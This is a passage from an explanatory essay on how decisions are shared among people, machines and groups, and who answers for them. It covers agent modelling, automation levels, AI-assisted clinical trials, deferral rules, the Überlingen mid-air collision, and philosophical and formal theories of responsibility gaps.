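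The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In an actor-critic system, which learns by trial and error, the actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict the real reward. In a detailed model, the actor and critic are two agents, and neither aims at the reward itself. If a coarser model leaves out the critic, the whole system is one agent that does aim at the reward.

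The algorithm can also merge agents that the researchers wanted to keep apart. In one example, a person and a robot take turns acting and share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The algorithm labels all their decisions as one agent's. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error, which occurs because the example breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope to correct it. A team theorist might accept the result, since the person and the robot are solving one problem, as the nurse and the technician are. Describing the pair as one agent can show what they are trying to achieve, but it hides that the robot does not know the goal.

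Jørgensen and colleagues have since proposed that a model treating a group as one agent is valid if it makes the same predictions as the detailed model, including predictions about the effects of interventions. They prove that the one-agent description of a simple actor-critic system meets this standard. Kenton and colleagues had only suggested that this description was an accurate alternative.

Jørgensen and colleagues also address a problem with defining agents by their behaviour. If the observer may assign any goal, every object counts as an agent, because even a rock behaves perfectly if it is assumed to be indifferent to every outcome. Treating the rock as an agent never leads to a false prediction, but it doesn't help predict anything. The researchers therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs in at least two situations. They prove that components whose behaviour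 rules never respond to anything else in the system cannot form a non-trivial agent, provided the simplified model keeps all the information the components act on. This fits the clinic's afternoon shift, where a fixed cut-off, a fixed checklist and a doctor who always signs do not combine into something that adapts.

The criterion also allows for degrees. In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues gave five countries a total of 1,000 citizens, and each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens gained from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and lost from the world's. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether they could predict the new results by treating each country c as one agent with the utility

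U_c = A_c q_c − B_c q_c² − D_c Q²

Here q_c is the country's pollution and Q is the world total. A_c and B_c describe the country's gains from polluting, and D_c describes its losses from total world pollution. The errors were compared with those of a baseline that predicted no change.

| How each country decides | Error, one agent per country | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
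| Median of the votes | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method charges voters for the losses their preferences cause others, and it selects the level that maximises the citizens' total utility. Its high score is almost guaranteed, because each citizen's utility has the same form as the country's, and so does their sum. The median result is more informative, because a median voter's choices need not follow such a formula. When a random citizen decides, each result is clearly one person's choice, and treating the country as an agent predicts worse than assuming that nothing changes.

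The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions, so it provides little evidence about real countries. But it does show that "the country decided" can be a testable claim that is true of only some procedures.

### Whom to question and what to repair

A patient harmed by needless treatment may learn little from hearing that the clinic decided, because this does not show whether to correct the checklist, the screen or the doctor's habits. A one-agent model omits this kind of detail by design. In the pollution example, A_c could be high because every citizen gains a little from pollution or because a few gain a great deal, and a campaigner would need to know which. An organisation may also find it convenient to name itself as the decision maker, because no individual then has to explain the decision.

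This is a good objection to stopping at the level of the system, but looking only at components can also hide a fault. An investigator who questioned the three judges would find that each had reasoned correctly, because the contradiction arises from the way the court combines their votes. Likewise, the nurse and the technician who both order treatment each follow a rule that would be right if the other never ordered any. Telling either one to stop raises the expected utility from 89.3 to 90.7, while requiring two orders raises it to 92.1 without changing either rule.

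Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed to a reasonable-looking model of the actor-critic system that could have led researchers to a wrong conclusion about safety. In this model, only the critic is an agent, and its only goal is to predict accurately, which implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world. But the system as a whole does try to influence the world, because the actor uses the critic's predictions to get more reward. An engineer needs to treat the whole system as one agent to predict what it will do, but as two agents, the actor and the critic, to change its behaviour.

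Examining the system's parts is more useful for the clinic's patient, because adding the quick test to the screen would have changed the result on its own. In the case of the three judges, no component is faulty, so the defendant's complaint belongs with whoever can change the rule on what the judges vote on.

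## Who decides when a person and a machine share a choice?

Before anyone can use a decision system, its designers must assign each task to a person or a machine, even if the people it affects later speak of the system as one decision maker. Engineers call this division of tasks function allocation, and they have looked for a general method since the 1950s.

### Lists and levels

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were studying air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at noticing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to assign each task to whichever was better at it.

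*Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999) describes two other methods. Leftover allocation automates everything that engineers can automate and gives people the rest. Economic allocation picks the division of work with the highest utility, which may combine profit, safety and other aims. Kaliardos and Hansman report that none of these methods has had much success in practice. Designers rarely have a single measure of what is best for a whole system, and they often include a person because no such measure exists. They also lack good models of how people think. Some tasks may be better left to a person even when a machine performs them better, because someone who only monitors a machine can lose track of what is happening but still has to take over when it fails. Fitts warned that his kind of list could mislead for this reason.

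Other engineers treated automation as a matter of degree. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale. This is a paraphrase of the version in Kaliardos and Hansman.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
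| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Selects and acts without regard to the person |

The clinic's screen is roughly at level 5, because treatment begins only if the doctor signs. But if she signs whenever the light is green, the screen operates close to level 7, since treatment always follows the light and she merely learns of it. The scale describes the permission the designers built in, which two doctors can use very differently.

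Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They distinguished four functions that engineers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A collision-avoidance system on an airliner, for example, tracks nearby aircraft, predicts their paths and selects a manoeuvre, but the pilot has to fly it. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that designers judge a proposed division of work first by its effects on the person, such as workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill.

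Their four functions cover what a system does while it is running. They do not include model formulation or outcome valuation as separate functions, and designers have usually completed both before anyone switches the system on. A hospital could therefore rate the clinic's software on all four functions without noticing who chose the cut-off.

### The case against dividing the work by level

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), argued that a machine cannot take over a piece of work and leave the rest unchanged. ("MABA-MABA" is an old abbreviation for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".) Automation creates new work because somebody has to set up the machine, monitor it and notice when it goes wrong. Moving one function up the scale therefore changes the functions that stay with people.

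The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* draws on research into what people and machines need from each other: the ability to predict each other's actions, enough shared knowledge to interpret each other's signals, and the ability to redirect each other when priorities change. Automated systems often fail on these points. They tend to break down suddenly under heavy load, which is when people need them most, whereas human performance usually gets worse gradually. A colleague can see that a tired nurse is struggling, but software may give no sign that it is near its limits.

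Suppose two machines are at level 6, so each acts unless a person vetoes it. The first gives the person two minutes and shows its evidence, while the second gives two seconds and shows nothing. Only the first lets the person share in the choice. The levels are therefore a poor guide to who decides, though they remain a useful shorthand for what software may do without approval. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board recommended that the Department of Defense abandon its debate over how to define such levels.

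### Decisions made before the system runs

Locating the decision maker is difficult partly because designers make many of the choices before anyone uses the machine. Kaliardos and Hansman call a process "Structured" if people can reduce it to well-defined rules, as in an ordinary computer program, and "Unstructured" if they cannot. Most decision systems contain both. When designers write a rule, they control how future decisions are made. If they leave part of the process Unstructured, they defer that control until the system is in operation. They can then optimise the system somewhat less in advance, but it can cope with situations they did not foresee.

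The distinction between making decisions and carrying them out does not match the one between people and machines. A nurse who works through a checklist carries out decisions made earlier by the people who wrote it. A neural network that has learned from examples may respond in a way its designer never specified.

People can also reopen a decision that designers meant to settle. The ground proximity warning system, introduced in 1974, alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain. The version that Kaliardos and Hansman describe measures how far the ground is directly below the aircraft and how fast it is getting closer. If these measurements cross one threshold, the system gives a caution such as "terrain", and if they cross a second, it gives the instruction "pull up". Because it cannot look ahead, it can miss a cliff or raise an alarm over a harmless hill. Airlines trained pilots to pull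 up immediately on the second warning unless they could see the ground, so the whole sequence was supposed to follow a rule. Pilots still sometimes delayed, and some ignored or disabled early versions because they gave so many false alarms, occasionally with fatal results.

Designers can take the final decision away from the pilot. The Airbus A320, for example, applies maximum thrust to prevent a stall without asking for consent. On the Boeing 777, a pilot who lets the speed fall too far has to push or pull harder on the controls but can still overcome the resistance. Kaliardos and Hansman point out that the Boeing design is only a warning if the added force is slight, and an override if the force is too great for a pilot to overcome. The engineer who sets that force therefore helps determine, years in advance, whether the pilot can overrule the automation. Airbus officials argued that technology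 should stop pilots from exceeding safe limits when it can. The argument for Boeing's approach is that pilots need control of the flight because they are responsible for it.

### The weight of advice

When a person can still depart from a machine's answer, researchers can measure how far the person moves towards it. They ask for an estimate, show the person the machine's estimate, and then ask for a final one. The weight of advice is

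(final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the clinic's doctor first puts the probability of infection at 0.10. The machine reports 0.20, and the doctor settles on 0.18. The weight is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.8, so the doctor moved four fifths of the way to the machine's figure. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the machine, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted its figure.

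Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore used this measure in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants guessing a person's weight from a photograph gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. In a later experiment, national security professionals making forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Expertise can therefore make people less willing to use a machine that would help them.

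The weight measures only how far an estimate moved, so a large weight does not guarantee any influence on the choice. The exact threshold for treatment in the original clinic table is 2/11, or about 0.182. The doctor above gave the machine a weight of 0.8 and ended at 0.18, just short of the threshold, so the patient goes home, as they would have on the doctor's first estimate. A second doctor starts at 0.18, hears the same 0.20 and finishes at 0.185. This doctor gives the machine a weight of only 0.25 but crosses the threshold and treats the patient.

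The formula also fails when the doctor and the machine agree or nearly agree at the start. If the doctor's first estimate is already 0.20, the formula gives 0/0. If it is 0.19, a trivial change produces a large and meaningless weight. The formula also requires a first estimate, which many real systems never collect because they show the machine's figure from the start.

### Agreement and overrides

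Hospitals and agencies more often record how frequently people override the machine. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 patients and override it in 100 cases. They look equally deferential. But an experimenter who had asked for their opinions beforehand might have found this:

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before seeing the advice | 850 | 500 |
| Changed to the machine's answer | 50 | 400 |
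| Kept a different answer | 100 | 100 |
| Share of disagreements the machine won | 33% | 80% |

Only the first doctor would have made most of the same decisions without the machine. The 90 per cent agreement and 10 per cent override rates do not distinguish the two doctors, just as an approval could not show whether a superior had real authority or had given in to a subordinate.

An override rate does not show whether the overrides were sensible. In a 2006 review of studies of drug safety alerts, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. Such rates could result from careless clinicians or from alerts that are mostly irrelevant. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what the right decision was. They also need to vary the advice to find out who caused the decision.

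### What the experiments found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. One plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising which advice to reject.

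More recent trials have tested professionals with language models, which are much more general than most of the systems in that analysis. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors to work through written cases. Those randomly assigned to use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and took about two minutes longer on each case. They did about as well as the model alone, scoring an estimated 0.9 points lower, but the uncertainty ranged from 9 points lower to 7 points higher, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. In the group's 2024 trial of diagnosis, access to the same model had not significantly helped doctors, although the model alone scored well above them.

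The later result may partly reflect the task, since managing a patient leaves more room for judgment than naming a disease. The design of the tool could matter too. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* by randomly assigning 70 clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when the clinician did, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The differences between the two designs, and between either design and the AI alone, were not statistically significant. But the order matters for working out who decided, because only the clinicians who went first recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

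These trials measured the benefit of advice that was usually good. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors who saw only correct advice averaged 85 per cent. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and were free to ignore the recommendations. Only the advice differed between the groups, so the experiment shows that the machine's advice changed their answers. But the study was small and used written cases, and doctors might check more carefully with a patient in front of them.

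In one Wisconsin court, by contrast, an algorithm's assessments of arrested people did not significantly improve a judge's decisions about cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) reports this result from a field trial in Dane County, where the judge saw the assessments in randomly chosen cases. Following the algorithm alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mostly by imposing unnecessary bail. Part of this comparison rests on statistical bounds, because nobody can observe what an arrested person would have done under a decision the judge did not make. The algorithm was a simple scoring rule based on factors such as age and past convictions, so the result provides little evidence about newer models.

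A larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), examined nearly 40,000 visits during ordinary practice at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. A language model checked clinicians' notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, but clinicians remained free to proceed as they wished. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the research.

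There is now better evidence that AI can improve the work of practising professionals, including in real clinics, than in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. There is still little evidence that a professional with a strong model makes better decisions than the model alone. The models in these trials date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may have widened the gap on written cases. If so, the person's contribution will depend increasingly on spotting the machine's mistakes, which the doctors in Qazi's study often failed to do.

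### Rules for passing cases to people

An organisation can use a deferral rule to divide cases between a machine and a person, instead of having a person review every answer. In the simplest version, the machine decides the cases where its confidence reaches a set threshold and passes the rest to a person.

Suppose a machine decides 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 4 per cent of them wrong, which is 28 errors. It passes the other 300 to people, who get 15 per cent wrong, which is 45 errors, bringing the total to 73. The people's error rate is nearly four times the machine's, but they received the harder cases, so the two rates do not show who is better.

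To judge the rule, we need to know how people and the machine would each have done on the other's cases. The figures below assume that the machine would have made 60 errors on the 300 hard cases and that people would have made 42 on the 700 easier ones. The third row shows a stricter threshold that passes another 200 cases to people. The machine makes 18 errors on those cases, and people would make 12.

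| Cases passed to people | Machine's errors | People's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| 300 | 28 | 45 | 73 |
| 500 | 10 | 57 | 67 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 87 | 87 |

Both divisions produce fewer errors than the machine alone or people alone, so a combination can succeed even if neither party improves the other's answers. The stricter threshold prevents six errors but requires 200 more human decisions. If the extra work tired people enough to raise their error rate on the 500 cases from 11.4 to 13 per cent, they would make 65 errors, and the total would rise to 75.

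Counting errors also implicitly treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose all the machine's errors are missed infections, which lose 90 points each in the original clinic table, and all the people's errors are needless treatments, which lose 20. With 300 cases passed on, the total loss is 28 × 90 + 45 × 20 = 3,420. With 500, it is 10 × 90 + 57 × 20 = 2,040. The stricter threshold reduces the number of errors by only 8 per cent but the harm by 40 per cent.

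Whoever sets the threshold therefore shapes every case, including those that a person decides. The setter determines that nobody will review the 700 cases that stay with the machine and that a doctor will review the other 300. The setter also determines how much time the doctor has for each case and what she can infer from receiving it. If she knows that the machine passes on only difficult cases, for example, she expects a difficult one before she opens the file. She may choose freely in each of her 300 cases, but she has no say over the 28 errors that never reach her.

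A machine's own confidence is a crude basis for the threshold. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) that the machine should learn to defer with the particular person in mind. In outline, it should pass on a case when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

Each case should go to whichever of the two, person or machine, would handle it better. The machine should therefore keep a case on which it has low confidence if the person would do even worse, and hand over a high-confidence case if the person has information it lacks. To apply this rule, designers need records of how people perform on every kind of case, but they will gradually lose such records once the machine has taken over the easy cases.

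The person's ability may also change. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain the fall. Even so, anyone who based a threshold on the earlier figure would have overestimated how often doctors later found adenomas without the AI.

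The best evidence for dividing cases comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard procedure or to screening in which AI first scored the images for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-scoring images and two read those with the highest scores, using the AI's marks as an aid. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. In 2026 Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 cancers diagnosed between screenings per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for AI-supported screening being no worse.

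The AI in this trial allocated the radiologists' attention by giving women with low scores one reader instead of two. It never cleared a woman by itself, and radiologists made every decision to recall a patient, but the score had already affected how likely each cancer was to be found. The trial changed both the number of readers and whether they saw the AI's marks, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the benefit.

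### The collision over Überlingen

These rules assume that only one component makes the final decision in each case. The airline crew that received opposite orders over Überlingen in 2002 had no clear rule for choosing between them. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (the BFU), reconstructs the events from flight recorders, radar and radio.

On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at right angles, both at about 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from the controller's radar display and disconnected the main telephone system. He was also handling a delayed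 Airbus, so he had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone him, but could not get through.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. It tracks other aircraft by their radio replies. If a collision seems likely, it first warns the crew of traffic and then issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

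At 21:34:42 universal time, both systems warned of traffic. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The instructor, who was in command, told the pilot at the controls to go down. At 21:34:56, as the pilot pushed the control column forward, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb. At the same moment, the Boeing's TCAS issued an instruction to descend, and the Boeing's captain obeyed.

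The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The pilot pulled back on the column and the descent stopped getting faster, but at 21:35:03 the controller repeated his order to descend, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

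Believing he had solved the problem, the controller turned back to the Airbus. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", but he did not notice the message. Five seconds later the Tupolev's TCAS called for a faster climb, and the copilot again told the others. The two aircraft collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only once the aircraft had more than 100 feet of vertical separation in the new direction. These two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions.

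The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

| Source of instructions | Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller only | Descends | Stays level | No collision |
| TCAS only | Climbs | Descends | No collision |
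| Both | Descends | Descends | Collision |

Instructions from either the controller or TCAS alone would probably have saved both aircraft. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the controller's order and the TCAS instruction for the Boeing to descend each score 1 for the collision, because removing either would have prevented it. Their equal scores do not mean they were equally at fault. TCAS had worked as designed, and the controller did not know about its instructions.

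The instructor had formal authority over the Tupolev and used it to follow the controller. TCAS had the most relevant information, because it had coordinated with the other aircraft. But the crew may not have known this. The BFU suggests the instructor may have been unaware that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite instruction. McCulloch's principle did not help here, because the crew could not tell which component had the necessary information.

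### The rule that failed to settle the conflict

The rules were unclear about what pilots should do when a TCAS advisory contradicts a controller. The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, described TCAS as an aid to pilots and preserved their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. They did not cover an advisory that came at the same time as a contrary order. A separate ICAO document contained a clear warning against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications.

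The documents closer to the crew were also unclear about whether TCAS or the controller had priority. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. The Tupolev's manual called following controllers' instructions one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. A European leaflet stated that pilots should follow the advisory when it conflicts with the controller's instruction, but it had no legal force for either airline. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the procedures differently.

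Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory even if a controller had given a contrary order before, during or after it. In 2004 the BFU again asked for uniform rules, including a ban on manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. ICAO's procedures now contain both requirements. Pilots may refuse an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. A later version of TCAS can reverse its instructions in more situations where one crew does not follow them.

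Under the new rule, TCAS still proposes one manoeuvre and the pilot still has to fly it, so the system remains at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. But the pilot no longer has to choose between TCAS and the controller, because ICAO has already made that choice. The BFU argued for settling it in advance partly on the grounds that a pilot has no better basis for deciding than TCAS does, particularly at night with seconds to spare. It also argued that the system works only if crews everywhere respond in the same way, since each crew's instruction is based on the assumption that the other crew will obey theirs.

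Under the rule, controllers still depended on a radio call to learn of an advisory. ICAO's procedures barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported following an advisory. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's crew made that report 23 seconds after the advisory, because the captain was alone at the controls when it sounded and the frequency was then busy. The BFU therefore also recommended that ICAO develop a way for aircraft to transmit advisories to controllers automatically.

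## Who answers for a choice that no single component made?

ICAO settled in advance what the next crew should do, but it could not settle who was responsible for the 71 deaths over Überlingen. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company that ran air traffic control in Zurich, of negligent homicide, and acquitted four others. The controller was not on trial. A man whose wife and two children had died in the collision had killed him in 2004. A German court, meanwhile, had held in 2006 that Germany itself was liable to the Tupolev's airline, because the aircraft collided in German airspace and the country had never validly handed control of it to a Swiss company. (Germany appealed, and the two sides later settled.)

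These answers can all be right, because they concern different questions. A component causes a choice if it makes the kind of difference that Halpern's equations describe, and a TCAS instruction can do that as well as a person can. People are to blame if they acted wrongly and had enough knowledge and freedom to act better. They must answer for a choice if they owe someone an explanation, a correction or compensation. An employer often has to pay for an employee's careless driving without having done anything wrong, and Germany's liability did not depend on a mistake by any German official that night.

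A responsibility gap exists when a harmful choice was made but no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Philosophers mostly argue about gaps in blame, while most of the law is about who must answer for the harm.

### Many hands and no hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. In a passage that Braham and van Hees quote in *Voids or Fragmentation*, he wrote that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in theory, to say which of them is morally responsible for the results. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which may punish a minister who knew nothing, and blaming everybody, which treats the minister and the filing clerk alike. He preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

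His approach assumes that a patient search will find someone responsible, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that sometimes no individual is. In the discursive dilemma, the three employees all opposed giving up their pay rise, yet their votes on the premises committed the group to giving it up. According to *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), each voter in such a case can cite their own consistent votes as evidence that they are not responsible for the result. Pettit proposed holding the group responsible as an agent in its own right. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, replied that both Thompson and Pettit had given up too quickly on holding individuals responsible.

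### Machines that keep learning

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias described a different gap. When a machine does harm, people usually blame the maker if the machine was faulty and the operator if the operator misused it. Both judgments assume that somebody could predict and control what the machine would do. Suppose the clinic's software retrained itself every night on the day's records, and after some months began to miss infections in older patients. The vendor never wrote the rule that produces these errors, and the doctor cannot see it. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to deserve blame, so society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

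One reply is that there is no responsibility gap. A vendor who lets medical software retrain itself unsupervised can know that errors are likely without foreseeing a particular one, and is to blame for taking that risk. Daniel Tigard argues more broadly in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. The reply works well for careless vendors, but it is weaker if the vendor tested the software every month, the hospital audited it, and the fault appeared between audits. One could call that bad luck, like an unknown side effect of a medicine. But a doctor who made the same error might have been to blame, which is why the patient may still feel that someone should answer for it.

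Others would fill the gap by assigning duties beforehand. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This determines who must answer, but volunteering for punishment does not mean the officer has done anything wrong. A duty to act is more useful. If the hospital names a physician who must audit the software each month, and she skips three audits, she is at fault for something she controlled.

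### Braham and van Hees on voids

Matthias's gap arises because a machine cannot be a moral agent, but a gap of Pettit's kind can arise even when every component is a competent adult. Pettit's kind is also better suited to proof.

Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for a result only if the person meets three conditions. The person must be an agent, able to plan and to tell right from wrong. The person's action must have been a cause, meaning a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were enough for the result. A single vote in an 11–0 election qualifies, since it is a necessary part of a set of six votes, which is enough to win. The person must also have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the result. A responsibility void is a result for which nobody involved meets all three conditions.

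In their simplest example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Grand Central Station and Café Central are equally likely, and they go to different ones. Both caused the failure to meet, but each had a 50 per cent chance of missing the other at either place, so neither had a better alternative and neither is responsible. If one friend had thought it 70 per cent likely that the other would go to the station, going to the café would have raised the chance of failure from 30 to 70 per cent, and she would have been responsible.

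By these conditions, Pettit's employees are not in a void, because any of them could have made the unwanted result less likely by voting against a premise he accepted. Pettit finds a void because he does not consider insincere voting a reasonable option. Which side is right seems to depend on what the group asked its members. An employee whose colleagues ask for his honest opinion of the danger has a good reason not to misreport it, and a group that insists on honesty accepts some risk of a void.

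Braham and van Hees also describe voids in which everybody acts on a justified but false belief. They think such cases are rare in committees but are less confident about other settings, where failures of coordination can do serious harm.

Their main theorem concerns what must be given up to rule out voids altogether. It uses the idea of fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of a result. Suppose a hiring committee ties between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair casts the deciding vote for Ben. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because she helped bring it about and could have made it less likely by voting for Charlie. She is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because her vote was the best way to avoid it. Charlie's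 supporter is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature.

The theorem states that a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must have a dictator, somebody who can force any possible outcome. It shows only that every other procedure can produce a void or fragmentation, not that this happens often. It also counts every feature of an outcome as potentially relevant and leaves out the formal roles people hold in real institutions.

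Braham and van Hees prefer fragmented responsibility to a void in which no one is responsible. That seems right in the clinic case. The vendor can answer for the missing test and the doctor for the needless treatment, so an investigator need not choose between them. But each can then argue that the other's part mattered more.

### Missile launches and elected dictators

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) get a sharper result by defining responsibility more strictly. They represent a decision procedure as a tree. At each branching point, every agent chooses from a set of available actions, and the combination of choices determines which branch the process takes. Each path ends in Yes or No. An agent is responsible for the result if, at some point along the path taken, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite result whatever the others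 did.

Their example is the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. If the President authorises a launch, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both.

| What happens | Who could have guaranteed the opposite? |
|---|---|
| The President authorises and both officers turn their keys | The President and each officer |
| The President authorises but at least one officer does not turn the key | Nobody |
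| The President does not authorise | Nobody |

All three people are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have stopped it. But nobody is responsible for a failure to launch, because even the President could not have guaranteed a launch when an officer might have refused.

The middle row shows how demanding the definition is. Suppose one officer turns their key and the other doesn't. The second officer's refusal alone made the difference, so their degree of responsibility would be 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the second officer is not responsible, because they could not have been sure at the time that the first would turn the other key. Many people would find that excuse weak. If responsibility requires guaranteed control, responsibility gaps will be common, because few people in an organisation can guarantee an outcome alone.

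Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path has a point at which one agent can guarantee either outcome, Yes or No. The agent can differ from path to path. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a matter or pass it to a committee of three. The committee members are never individually responsible, because none can guarantee a majority. The dean is responsible for every result, including the committee's choices, because the dean could have settled the matter at the start.

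Having such an agent on every path clearly closes every gap. To prove the converse, suppose Ann is the first person on some path who can guarantee any result, and she can guarantee Yes but not No. Nobody else can guarantee No at that point, since two people cannot guarantee opposite results. If Ann keeps making moves that keep Yes guaranteed, the process can always continue in a way that never gives her the power to force No. It then ends in a Yes that nobody could have prevented, before or after Ann's turn. That Yes is a gap, so in a gap-free procedure the first person who can guarantee one result must be able to guarantee both.

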